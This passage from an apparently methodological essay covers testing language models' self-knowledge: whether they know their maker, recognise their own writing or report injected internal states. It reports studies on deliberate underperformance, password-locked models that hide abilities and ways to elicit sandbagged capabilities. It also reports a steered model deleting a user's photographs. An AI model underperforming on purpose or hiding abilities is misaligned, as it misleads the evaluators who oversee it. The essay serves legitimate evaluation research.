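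- Caution under uncertainty. The model has some evidence but doesn't think it is enough to act on. It might judge that company X probably made it and still keep to English as the safer default.
- A conflicting instruction or persona. A business may have told the model always to reply in English, or to play a character with a different maker.
- Deliberate underperformance. The model does worse than it could on purpose, because a low score serves some other aim.

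A scorer that checks only for French gives all of these a 0, the same score it gives for ignorance. All of them except refusals usually look like ignorance to a human reader too.

### Counting refusals separately

If a model replies in French in 55 of 100 trials where French is correct, replies in English in 5 and refuses in 40, a scorer that treats refusals as wrong answers reports 55%. But the model is right in 55 of the 60 trials it attempts, or 92%. The 55% measures how often the model does the task, while the 92% is closer to a measure of what it knows, though it may be too high because some models refuse mainly when they are unsure. If a tester reports all three counts, readers can work out both figures.

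Removing refusals changes a score less when there are few of them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether models could tell human writing from AI writing. They scored 36,427 of 37,575 documents, after removing refusals and documents with ambiguous labels. Counting every removed document as an error would lower a plain accuracy score by about 3 percentage points, compared with 37 in the example above.

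### Denials in 115 models

A trained denial is harder to spot than a refusal because it looks like an answer. If a model would say "I have no preferences" whether or not it had any, the reply isn't evidence either way.

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured how often 115 models from more than 25 providers deny having preferences or experiences, using 4,595 conversations, about 40 per model. DeTure first asked the model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, and the model then responded to that prompt. Finally, the model described what its thinking had been like and rated that thinking on 16 scales, such as one from "automatic" to "intentional".

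A conversation received one point for a denial in the first turn and one for a denial in the last, with half a point for hedging instead of denying. The model's score was:

denial rate = average points per conversation ÷ 2

Across all conversations, models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first turns and denied having experiences in 18.0% of last turns. Most models seldom did either, but seven exceeded 25% in both turns. Most of these seven were Qwen 3.5 models, which made denials in 82–95% of conversations. GPT-5.1 went from 5% in the first turn to 85% in the last. Its denial rate is therefore at least 45%, the same as for a model at 45% in both turns. The single number doesn't show how much GPT-5.1's answer depended on the question.

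Nobody knows whether the denials are false, and DeTure doesn't claim to. The study is also only indirect evidence that training caused them, because DeTure infers this mainly from how denial rates cluster by company and did not examine how the companies trained their models. Language models labeled the replies, with human checks on a sample, and DeTure concedes that a reply calling the question uncertain could get the same label as a flat denial. The survey may also have provoked denials, since a question about the "affective temperature" of a model's thinking presupposes that the thinking has one.

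On facts that researchers can check, a model's rate of denial can differ a lot between two questions in the same conversation. A model may give its stock denial when a question about its writing or internal state sounds like a question about consciousness.

### A test in which "no" is usually right

Testing whether a model recognizes its own writing is a good way to separate caution from ignorance, because researchers know who wrote each text. Blandfort and Pawar describe the evidence on this ability as contested. Li and colleagues point out that a model has no memory of writing a text in an earlier conversation, so it has to judge from regularities in the writing.

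Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and answered, yes or no, whether it had written each one. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%, because other models wrote nine out of ten texts.

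In its reasoning on one text, GPT-5 was cautious and leaned toward "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That was sensible on these texts, because before the model reads a text, the odds that it wrote it are only 1 to 9. If the style is five times as likely in the model's own writing as in the others', the odds rise to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%, and "no" is still the better answer. The evidence has to favor the model's authorship by more than 9 to 1 before "yes" is more likely to be right. If the model treats a false claim as three times as bad as a missed one, the evidence has to favor its authorship by more than 27 to 1.

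Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of recognition here. The table compares four invented models. The two in the middle rows are equally good at recognizing their own writing (both have a d′ of about 1.5) and differ only in how readily they claim a text as their own.

| Model | Own texts claimed | Others' texts claimed | Accuracy on Bai's mix | Accuracy with both kinds weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
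| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Recognizes its writing, claims readily | 60% | 10% | 87% | 75% |
| Recognizes its writing, claims cautiously | 25% | 1.4% | 91% | 62% |
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |

The cautious model uses the threshold that maximizes accuracy on this mix of texts, yet it beats a model that always answers "no" by only about one point. The model that readily claims texts as its own does worse than that baseline, even though it recognizes 60% of its own texts.

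Treating refusals as answers can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Bai and colleagues counted any reply without the word "yes" as a "no", so a model that refused to answer would have been marked correct on nine texts out of ten.

However, caution can't explain why the averages fell below 90%. A model that always answers "no" would score 90%, and only false claims of authorship can lower a score further. GLM 4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also made many false claims. The lowest accuracy on the longer texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% a model would score by always answering "yes". These results are fairly good evidence that the models making such claims couldn't recognize their own writing in this setting, since caution wasn't stopping them from saying "yes".

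GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never said "yes", so we can conclude much less about them. Bai and colleagues report that these models had high precision, meaning that they were usually right when they did say "yes". A cautious model with some ability to recognize its own writing would produce this pattern, but so few "yes" answers are weak evidence.

In a second task, the models could not answer "no" and had to choose the author from a list of all ten models. They were right 10.3% of the time at one text length and 10.9% at the other, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families wrote only 40% of the texts. In the reasoning that Bai and colleagues could read, the models often linked good writing with a few famous families.

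This is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than the yes-or-no scores, but the task also required a model to find its own name on the list. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that "gpt-5" wasn't real because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. A model that makes this mistake can't name itself even if it recognizes its own style. When asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models named the right family every time, while GLM identified itself as Claude in half of its answers. But asking for the family instead of the exact model didn't improve the results in a small preliminary experiment.

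Bai and colleagues also gave the models the list of possible authors before the yes-or-no question, and it made little difference. They took this as a sign that unclear instructions weren't to blame. The list addresses missing context, but it doesn't remove the reason for caution, since a model that sees ten possible authors has a better reason than before to answer "no".

### Judging one text or choosing between two

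A model that has to pick which of two texts it wrote can't cautiously say it wrote neither. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, either of the two invented models that recognize their own writing would choose correctly in about 86% of pairs.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on recognizing their own writing and found higher median accuracy when texts were shown in pairs than when they were shown one at a time. To make the single-text version fairer to cautious models, they told each model that it had written half of the texts. They also weighted its own texts and the others' equally, so that always answering "no" would score 50%.

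When a model has to pick out its own text from a pair, a failure is more informative but a pass is less so, because the model can compare the texts on something other than authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that Llama3-8b-Instruct often used length as a cue. When they trimmed the texts to equal length, it lost most of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chatbots, though it could still tell it from human writing. But a model's knowledge that it writes at length can be a form of self-knowledge. The base model also used length, but took the longer text to be someone else's.

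Differences in text quality are a more serious problem. St. Amand and colleagues used nearly identical prompts to ask which text was better, and the models mostly chose the text they claimed to have written. Differences in preference accounted for 61–89% of the variation in recognition scores for pairs, depending on the type of text. Models identified their own text very well against weaker writers but did worse than chance against stronger ones. A model that claims the better text as its own will answer wrongly whenever the other writer's text is better, even if it has some knowledge of its own style.

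Some recognition probably remains after accounting for quality. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against a writer with the same rating from human voters. The estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations with pairs and for 19 of 23 with single texts. They had too few closely matched models to confirm this directly.

Ackerman and Panickssery removed the effect of caution in another way. They gave Llama 3 8B one text at a time and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "Yes" after its own text than after the human-written one, however low both probabilities were. It did so 52–66% of the time across four sets of texts, clearly above chance on three of them. The model was weak at recognizing its own text even when it didn't have to commit to a "yes", so caution wasn't its main problem.

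### When a classifier supplies the answer

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, argued that models can internally distinguish their own texts from others' but fail to express this when they see one text at a time. Their method raised average single-text accuracy from 39.4% to 83.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 48.7% to 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 48.8% to 88.0% for a DeepSeek model. It works in four steps:

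1. Give the model texts whose authors the researchers know, ask whether it wrote them, and record the vector h (a list of numbers) that its last layer computes just before it answers.
2. Find the 64 directions that best summarize these vectors for the model's own texts, and another 64 for the other texts. Call the two sets V_s and V_o.
3. For a new text, measure how strongly its vector lines up with each set, E_s = ‖V_sᵀh‖ and E_o = ‖V_oᵀh‖. If E_s is larger, classify the text as the model's own.
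4. Add a large push toward the word that expresses this decision, h + 100d, where d is the direction for that word. Then let the model answer.

The objection is that the third step determines the model's answer in advance. The researchers fitted a classifier on labeled texts, and the push makes the model state the classifier's result. Ackerman and Panickssery had already shown that pushing Llama 3 8B in the right direction could make it claim or deny having written any text, whoever the author was. The higher accuracy therefore comes entirely from the classifier choosing the right direction.

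The classifier gets its information from the model's own vectors, but a model's internal activity reflects many features of any text it reads. Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen's activity also differs between human writing and ChatGPT's, though Qwen wrote neither. A classifier could use such differences to label texts "mine" and "not mine" even if the model has no notion of which texts are its own.

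In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a probe to tell Llama 3.1 8B's news summaries from human ones, and it reached 98.0% accuracy. The same probe was 98.7% accurate on summaries by Ministral 3 8B, a different company's model. The probe had apparently learned to detect AI writing, with little that was specific to Llama. A probe fitted to Ministral dropped from 99.9% on Ministral's own summaries to 77–81% on those of Llama models, so some of what it had learned was more specific.

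Zhou and colleagues have one result that bears more directly on the model. When they asked Qwen whether it had written a text, its own texts became more distinct from the rest in a plot of its internal activity, while human and ChatGPT texts blended together. This would be expected if the question made Qwen sort texts into "mine" and "not mine". A plot is weak evidence, though. A better test would be to check whether Qwen's internal activity identifies Qwen's texts more accurately than another model's internal activity does.

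If half the texts are the model's own, guessing gives 50%, and so does always answering "no". Qwen's starting score of 39.4% must therefore come from systematic mistakes, such as crediting itself with the better text, or from replies the scorer couldn't accept. Separate counts of refusals and unreadable answers would show which.

### Greater certainty when continuing one's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition without relying on the model's answers. They measured entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next fragments of text:

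H = −Σ p log p

The sum covers every possible next fragment, and p is each fragment's probability. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one fragment all the probability and about 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two.

In one experiment, five chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. Each model then processed all five sets of answers and had its lowest entropy on its own answers. A general difference in how predictable the models' writing is doesn't explain this result, because all five should then have been most certain about the same model's answers.

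The effect grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 at about 70 billion. The base version of OLMo-3 32B showed essentially no advantage on its own text. The advantage appeared after the first stage of post-training, but only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Later stages extended it to other positions.

This could be recognition, or it could be a response to predictable text. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is mostly predictable to it. G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising text lowers the entropy of even a base model's next-token predictions. When they altered the internal activity that tracks surprise in Llama 3.1 70B, the entropy changed accordingly. At least part of the effect therefore doesn't require a concept of "self". The base model's lack of an advantage doesn't rule out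 predictability as an explanation, since a base model's own writing may be less predictable.

Predictability doesn't explain what models say about authorship. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B finds famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, highly predictable but almost never claims to have written them. The model gave an average probability of 85–88% to having written its own summaries. It was about as confident about its base model's summaries, so it may have been recognizing text that it could have written. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, predictability was at best weakly related to Llama 3 8B's choices, and the model would often have done better by relying on predictability.

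Predictability also depends on what else is in the prompt. In Ardoin and colleagues' experiment, when Llama 3.1 8B could see the news article, its own summaries were almost always more predictable to it than the human ones. Without the article, they were more predictable only 48% of the time. Bai and colleagues showed their models only the text, whereas St. Amand and colleagues also showed the task that had produced it. A model that could use predictability as a clue would have had much less useful information in Bai and colleagues' test.

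*Self-preference*, a model's tendency to favor its own work when it grades answers, provides related evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that the grading models found similarly predictable. Among the most predictable outputs, bias measured 1.48 on a coding test and 1.03 on a health test, where 1 means no bias. Predictability therefore doesn't explain all of the bias, at least on the coding test. The bias was stronger for outputs that a model identified as its own, but this could also happen if models identify outputs as their own because they think those outputs are good.

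G. and Lindsey tested directly whether a model's answers use the same signal as its entropy. They told Llama 3.1 70B there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to judge. In one example, the user asked it to think of a food, and they started its reply with "Haggis is". The model usually noticed the interference. They then replaced its stored processing of the question with the processing of a request to describe haggis. The probability that it reported interference fell below 1% for four of the five topics and to 16% for the fifth.

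The model seems to have compared the reply with what it had intended to write. When the researchers made only the part of the change that involved entropy and surprise, the model's verdict stayed the same, but the rest of the change reversed it on its own. A drop in entropy therefore indicates that the model processes its own text differently, but the model may not be able to use that signal to tell whether it wrote a text. The experiments used older models and simple prompts.

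### Which author "you" refers to

A persona can change a model's answer about whether it wrote a text, even when the model and the text stay the same. G. had Llama 3.1 70B write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged whether it had written them, answering either as the ordinary assistant or as one of the characters. As the assistant, it gave an average probability of 89% to having written the librarian's summaries and 5% to the pirate's. As the pirate, it gave 97% for the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon only 30% for the pirate's.

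The same weights produced the pirate's summaries and the assistant's denial that it wrote them. That denial was wrong if "you" means the program, but right if it means the character now speaking. A tester who gives a model a persona and then scores its claims of authorship has to decide which meaning is correct, and should tell the model.

### What the dispute settles

Bai and colleagues' results no longer describe the best models. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They were right at most 35% of the time for texts from the other eight developers, and usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's. Naming a company is easier than naming one of its models, but the gap between 98% and Bai's near-chance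 results is too large for that alone to explain.

A model that recognizes Anthropic's style and knows that Anthropic made it can conclude that a text may be its own. This is usable information about itself, even if the model recognizes rival models' styles in the same way. G. found signs that Llama 3.1 70B uses some of the same processes to recognize its own writing and that of famous human authors.

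Bai's test shows that several 2025 models falsely claimed authorship and that their choices from the list were almost unrelated to who had written the text. It doesn't show whether GPT-5 and the other models that nearly always said "no" recognized their own writing to some degree without saying so. The later studies haven't settled whether a model can distinguish its own writing from that of a closely related model that writes equally well. To find out, a researcher could pair a model's texts with equally good ones from another model in the same family, tell the model that it wrote exactly one of each pair, and count refusals separately from wrong choices.

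## Few-shot examples and fine-tuning as ways to draw out self-knowledge

When a model fails the French-or-English task, a researcher who suspects that it knows its maker can try to remove the obstacle and retest it. Few-shot examples can show the model how the rule works and what a finished answer looks like. Fine-tuning can do that too, and can also change habits that a prompt may not, such as refusing to discuss the model's origins or answering "no" to every question about its internal state.

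A test of self-knowledge is meant to find out whether a model already knows a fact about itself, but few-shot examples and fine-tuning can each teach it that fact. The examples or training data therefore have to supply everything the task requires except that fact.

### Examples about other models

A prompt can teach the French-or-English rule through worked examples about other models, as long as it includes each model's maker. Suppose a fictional company called Alder makes a model called Heron, and another fictional company called Birch makes one called Magpie.

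| Model in the example | Its maker | Company named in the rule | Correct language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Alder | Alder | French |
| Heron | Alder | Birch | English |
| Magpie | Birch | Alder | English |
| Magpie | Birch | Birch | French |

Each example contains the rule, an everyday question and a complete reply in the right language. Every name appears equally often with French and with English, so a model can't succeed by associating a name with a language. It has to check whether the company in the rule made the model in the example.

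In the test item that follows, the tester tells the tested model that the next reply is its own, states the rule with the name of a real AI company, and asks how to boil an egg. The tester doesn't say who made the tested model. As before, the tester varies the company, naming the true maker in half of the trials.

These examples can help a model understand the instruction, combine the fact with the rule, and answer in a form the scorer accepts. They probably won't stop a refusal, and they can't supply the maker's name. If a model fails without them and reliably passes with them, it most likely knew its maker already and had trouble with the rule. The examples may also cause new errors. After reading four replies written for Heron and Magpie, a model might keep answering as Magpie or copy the language of the last example, so the tester should vary the order.

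Berglund and colleagues used a similar safeguard in their experiments with made-up chatbots. They added demonstrations from three other chatbots, so that the models could learn to act on descriptions without seeing the tested tasks performed. Without paraphrased descriptions of the tested chatbots, these demonstrations didn't raise accuracy above that of an untrained model, so they couldn't make up for facts the models hadn't learned.

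### How a set of examples leaks the answer

A careless tester might address the examples to the tested model itself and fill in the correct replies. "If Alder made you, reply in French" would be followed by an English reply, and the same instruction naming company X, the model's actual maker, would be followed by a French one. When the test item names company X again, the model only has to copy the language of the earlier reply.

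Examples can leak information without naming company X. Suppose the model starts out treating eight companies as equally likely to have made it. Three examples in which it correctly replies in English rule out three of them, which raises the chance that company X made it from 1 in 8 to 1 in 5. Examples that name the makers of several well-known models but conspicuously leave out one company could have a similar effect.

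Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why a single example can help so much. If only one of eight possible rules fits the example, a learner can rule out the other seven. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could correctly write "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may show which kind of answer the tester wants. Few-shot prompting therefore works well when an instruction is unclear. But an example can also reveal the answer. If the question is who made the model, a single reply in French can narrow eight possible makers to one.

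To check for leaks, a tester can give the same prompt to models from other companies. If a model made by company Y also replies in French when the rule names company X, the examples probably reveal the answer. The tester can also run this check with a simple program whose only input is the prompt.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran the second kind of check on published experiments. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a model's internal activity, shown the model examples of inputs with their labels, and asked it to label new inputs. They took success as evidence that the model had access to its internal states. In one experiment, the labels described how strongly a model held to a fact such as "The capital of France is Paris" when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B chose the correct label out of three 46% of the time on one measure and 54% on another.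 A simple classifier given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. Since the classifier had no access to the model's processing of the prompt, the model could have reached its scores without that access too.

In another experiment, the labels came from internal activity that tracked whether a sentence described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The models' original success was therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge. Their failure with the new labels is weaker evidence that they lack it, since an arbitrary pattern of internal activity may be harder to learn from examples.

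### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

To find out how well fine-tuning draws out an ability, researchers need models that are known to have the ability but don't show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then measured how much of the hidden performance fine-tuning could recover without the password.

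When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a worked solution to a math problem, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter carries little information and is easy to memorize. The French-or-English task is more like multiple choice, since each reply amounts to a choice between two languages. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, adding more of them didn't bring performance up to the hidden level.

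Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in other subjects too. This is good evidence of elicitation, because examples about one subject can't have taught the model the answers in another.

Greenblatt and colleagues also credit a model only with abilities that a reasonable prompt can bring out. They exclude prompts that provide the ability, such as a translation prompt that includes a French–English dictionary. Similarly, a prompt that states who made the model provides the knowledge it is supposed to draw out.

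Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) found in *The Elicitation Game* that fine-tuning could recover a model's hidden abilities, but adding a fixed vector to its internal activity as it answered could not. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested a different edit, which set part of the activity to the value it takes when the model is answering properly. On multiple-choice questions, this edit recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance in eleven models, as much as fine-tuning did.

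The edit inserted the same values for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers. It is therefore better evidence that the model already had the ability than the method of Zhou and colleagues, who pushed a model toward whichever answer a classifier had chosen for each text. The edit would be less useful for testing whether a model knows who made it, because the answer is always the same and a fixed edit could contain it.

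The edits recovered hidden coding ability in three models built for programming but were unreliable in a general reasoning model. They failed against a more robust lock that keeps disrupting the model's activity as it runs. Edits that worked on models told to underperform didn't work on models trained to underperform, and vice versa.

Natural failures may differ from those of password-locked models, which may have learned a simple switch. A model that naturally fails to use a fact about itself may do so for reasons that vary with the context. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they trained their models to do the tasks well when the password was present, which probably made the ability easier to draw out. Few developers train a model that thoroughly on, say, which questions it tends to get wrong. Even among password-locked models, small ones that had the lock from the start of training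 needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it later. If a few demonstrations don't help a model that fails naturally, that is only modest evidence that it lacks the self-knowledge.

### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models could learn to predict their own answers. They gave a model the start of a Wikipedia sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be, without letting it write the continuation or any reasoning. Before training, models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. They then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of task that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

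The examples might only have taught GPT-4o what GPT-4o usually writes. To check, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

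In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about its earlier self would have shown the opposite pattern. (Self-prediction training can itself change the behavior being predicted, which calls for a separate check.)

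These results suggest that the models drew on something besides the training examples. Binder and colleagues propose that a model internally computes the start of its reply and then derives the property in question from it. If so, the training taught the models to use a computation they could already perform.

The skill was narrow. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their reply. A model can't work out a whole review before producing its first word, so these failures fit the proposed mechanism. They provide little evidence about whether a model could make these predictions if it were allowed to reason first.

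Success did not always depend on access to the model's own processing. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer under pressure from the user, but GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Apparently, any capable model could learn that pattern from the examples.

Self-prediction training also did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge. On a broad set of questions about a model's nature and circumstances, the only clear improvement was on a task much like the training. If a researcher used this training to draw out self-knowledge in general, and the model then failed a question about its maker, the researcher would learn almost nothing about whether it knew the answer.

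### A state that models act on but do not report

The hardest case so far comes from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), which studies injected "pain", a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. The experiments don't test whether a model feels anything. Ferrara added the pattern to Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

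The injection affected behavior. When the larger Qwen model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it never deleted the photographs in normal operation, but it did in 80% of trials with the pain pattern and 29% with the sadness pattern. A probe reading the models' activity just before they answered distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy.

The models almost never named the state. The two smaller models did not name pain at all in 35 of 36 combinations of model version, wording and injection strength. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials. But it also did so in 3 of the same 120 when it reread its altered answer with the injection removed, so the text alone could account for nearly all of these reports. The larger Qwen model named pain in none of 2,880 trials with an injection.

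Ferrara then fine-tuned the models on 80 tasks to report the state. The text was identical whichever pattern was present, so the models could learn the right answer only from their internal activity. They named the state correctly on all 40 new tasks.

The perfect score doesn't show whether the training revealed an ability the models already had or gave them a new one, because they learned to identify random patterns just as well. Nobody would suppose they could report those patterns before the training.

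Tests on new states suggest that fine-tuning installed the ability to report states rather than revealing it. Ferrara trained models on six patterns, including pain and fear, and tested them on five others, including sadness and anger. Under the wording used in training, Qwen named the new states 0–6% of the time and Llama never did. Qwen called sadness "pain" in every trial. A general ability to report internal states should have carried over better. However, when Ferrara asked Qwen more directly how it was at that moment, it correctly named anger in 51% of trials, but sadness in only 17.5%. The training had also never rewarded the names of the new states, which may have discouraged the models from using them. Ferrara grants that training "can create a reporting computation rather than reveal an existing one".

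Several other explanations for the models' original failure to report pain found little support. Changing the wording, removing the option of answering "nothing" and letting the models describe themselves freely did not produce reports of pain beyond what could be inferred from the text. Asking while the injection was still active made little difference at moderate strength. At high strength, Llama named pain in 38% of its reports about itself, but also in 38% of its judgments of a neutral passage by someone else. Removing Qwen's trained denial of feelings didn't help either. Under one wording, the smaller Qwen model then reported a push with no emotional character in at least 90% of trials, including those with no injection.

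A trained habit seems to be part of why models fail to detect injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that models perform substantially better when researchers suppress the activity associated with refusal or add a learned bias vector, which is a set of numbers. Because the vector is the same in every trial, it can't indicate which trials contain an injection, so the improvement is good evidence of an ability that models don't fully use with ordinary prompts.

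For pain, the better explanation is that the untrained models had no usable self-knowledge of the state. A probe could read the information, but none of the reasonable prompts Ferrara tried got the models to report it, and training gave them a narrow way to do so. The models were from 2024 and had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Telling what training revealed from what it taught

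One precaution is to keep the self-fact being tested out of the training data. A researcher could prepare a model for the French-or-English task by fine-tuning it on rules about other self-facts, such as whether it can process images, and then test it on its maker. The data must also leave out anything that implies the answer, which is hard to ensure. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with words assigned at random. The model learned to give the assigned words when asked "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. Training on examples of the model's behavior, without any statements about the model, was enough to create a self-fact and the ability to report it.

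Comparing a model trained on a fact with one that wasn't can show where the first model's knowledge of that fact came from. Berglund and colleagues rewarded LLaMA-7B models for writing positive movie reviews and gave a far larger, undisclosed reward for writing in German. Models previously trained on descriptions of a German-speaking chatbot soon replied in German 88% of the time. Control models, trained on the same data without those descriptions, never found the larger reward.

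Another way to test for the same problem is to train a different model on the same data. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one model from company X and another from company Y on identical examples. If each model then replies in French only when the rule names its own maker, the shared examples can't explain why the models differ. If both reply in French when the rule names company X, the examples have taught them to.

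Researchers can also compare how much training each model needs. Donoway and colleagues measure this in bits. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. They then add up how far these losses exceed the finished model's average loss on new examples:

excess description length = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

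A model might start by giving the correct answer to a two-way choice a 50% probability, a loss of 1 bit, and end by giving it 95%, a loss of about 0.07 bits. The loss above that final level adds up to about 0.93 bits if the model gets there after one example, and about 93 bits if its loss falls steadily over 200 examples. *Bits That Count* reports that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues warn that models tend to learn the format of an answer before its content, so a rapid early gain may come only from learning the format. They recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer.

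In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) limited the number of trainable parameters. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations but rarely in short ones. Training 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model was enough to bring the distress out in full. Behaviors Gemma had no known tendency toward, such as answering English questions in Greek, needed at least 25%. The comparison works only in a middle range, because a model learns nothing with too few trainable parameters and learns any of the behaviors with all of them. Some behaviors are harder to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues ran the same training on models without the tendency as a further control.

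Neither measure works well for a fact as small as the maker's name. Picking one company out of eight takes only 3 bits of information, so a model could learn the name from scratch about as quickly as it could be reminded of it. Facts that differ from question to question are more suitable. Suppose a researcher trains a model on 10 examples, each showing whether it can answer a particular question, and the model then accurately predicts its own success on 490 others. The 10 examples can't contain the answers for the other 490, but they could teach a general rule, such as that questions about obscure dates are hard. Training a second model on the same 10 examples would show how much of the first model's accuracy such a rule could explain.

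## What to rule out before concluding that self-knowledge is missing

When a model fails a task that tests whether it knows a fact about itself, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. A tester can reread saved replies without running the model again, while a control prompt requires another batch of trials. Fine-tuning comes last because it takes the most work and can teach the model the fact being tested.

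Suppose a tester gives a model the French-or-English task 200 times. The rule names the model's real maker, company X, in 100 trials and other companies in the rest. The scorer counts a reply as French only if every line is in French, and the model passes 4 of the 100 trials where French is correct.

### Read and sort the replies

The tester should begin by reading failed replies, along with any reasoning traces. If one fault causes 10% of the failures, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. Some passes are worth reading too, because a model may pass a test, such as one that requires a reply in French, for the wrong reason.

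In this case the tester sorts all 200 replies by hand.

| Reply | Rule names company X | Rule names another company |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely in French | 4 | 4 |
| French after an English opening | 8 | 7 |
| English | 68 | 69 |
| Refusal | 20 | 20 |

The scorer rejected 8 replies that were correct apart from their opening, but even counting those, the model shows no sign of using knowledge of its maker. Leaving out refusals, it chose French in 15% of trials (12 of 80) when the rule named its maker and in 14% (11 of 80) when the rule didn't. If it had chosen French 12 times when the rule named its maker and never otherwise, the score of 4% would have hidden good evidence that it knows who made it.

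One reply isn't always enough to tell whether a model refuses a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 replies from Llama 3.1 8B to each prompt, generated with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how much chance affects the output). A single reply matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three replies matched it for 95%. A tester who wants to set aside the prompts that a model refuses should therefore collect at least three replies per prompt.

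### Supply the fact

The next step is the supplied-fact control, in which the tester adds "Your developer is company X" to the prompt and changes nothing else. The rule should again name company X in only half of the trials, because the added sentence might make the model reply in French regardless of the rule.

If the model still replies in English when French is correct, it has trouble with something other than the missing fact, such as the rule or the language. The original failures then provide almost no evidence about self-knowledge, and the tester should fix the task before continuing. If the model replies in French in 95% of the trials that name company X and almost never in the others, it can do everything the task requires once it has the fact. Ackerman's game about who knows what included a similar control, a list of what each player knew.

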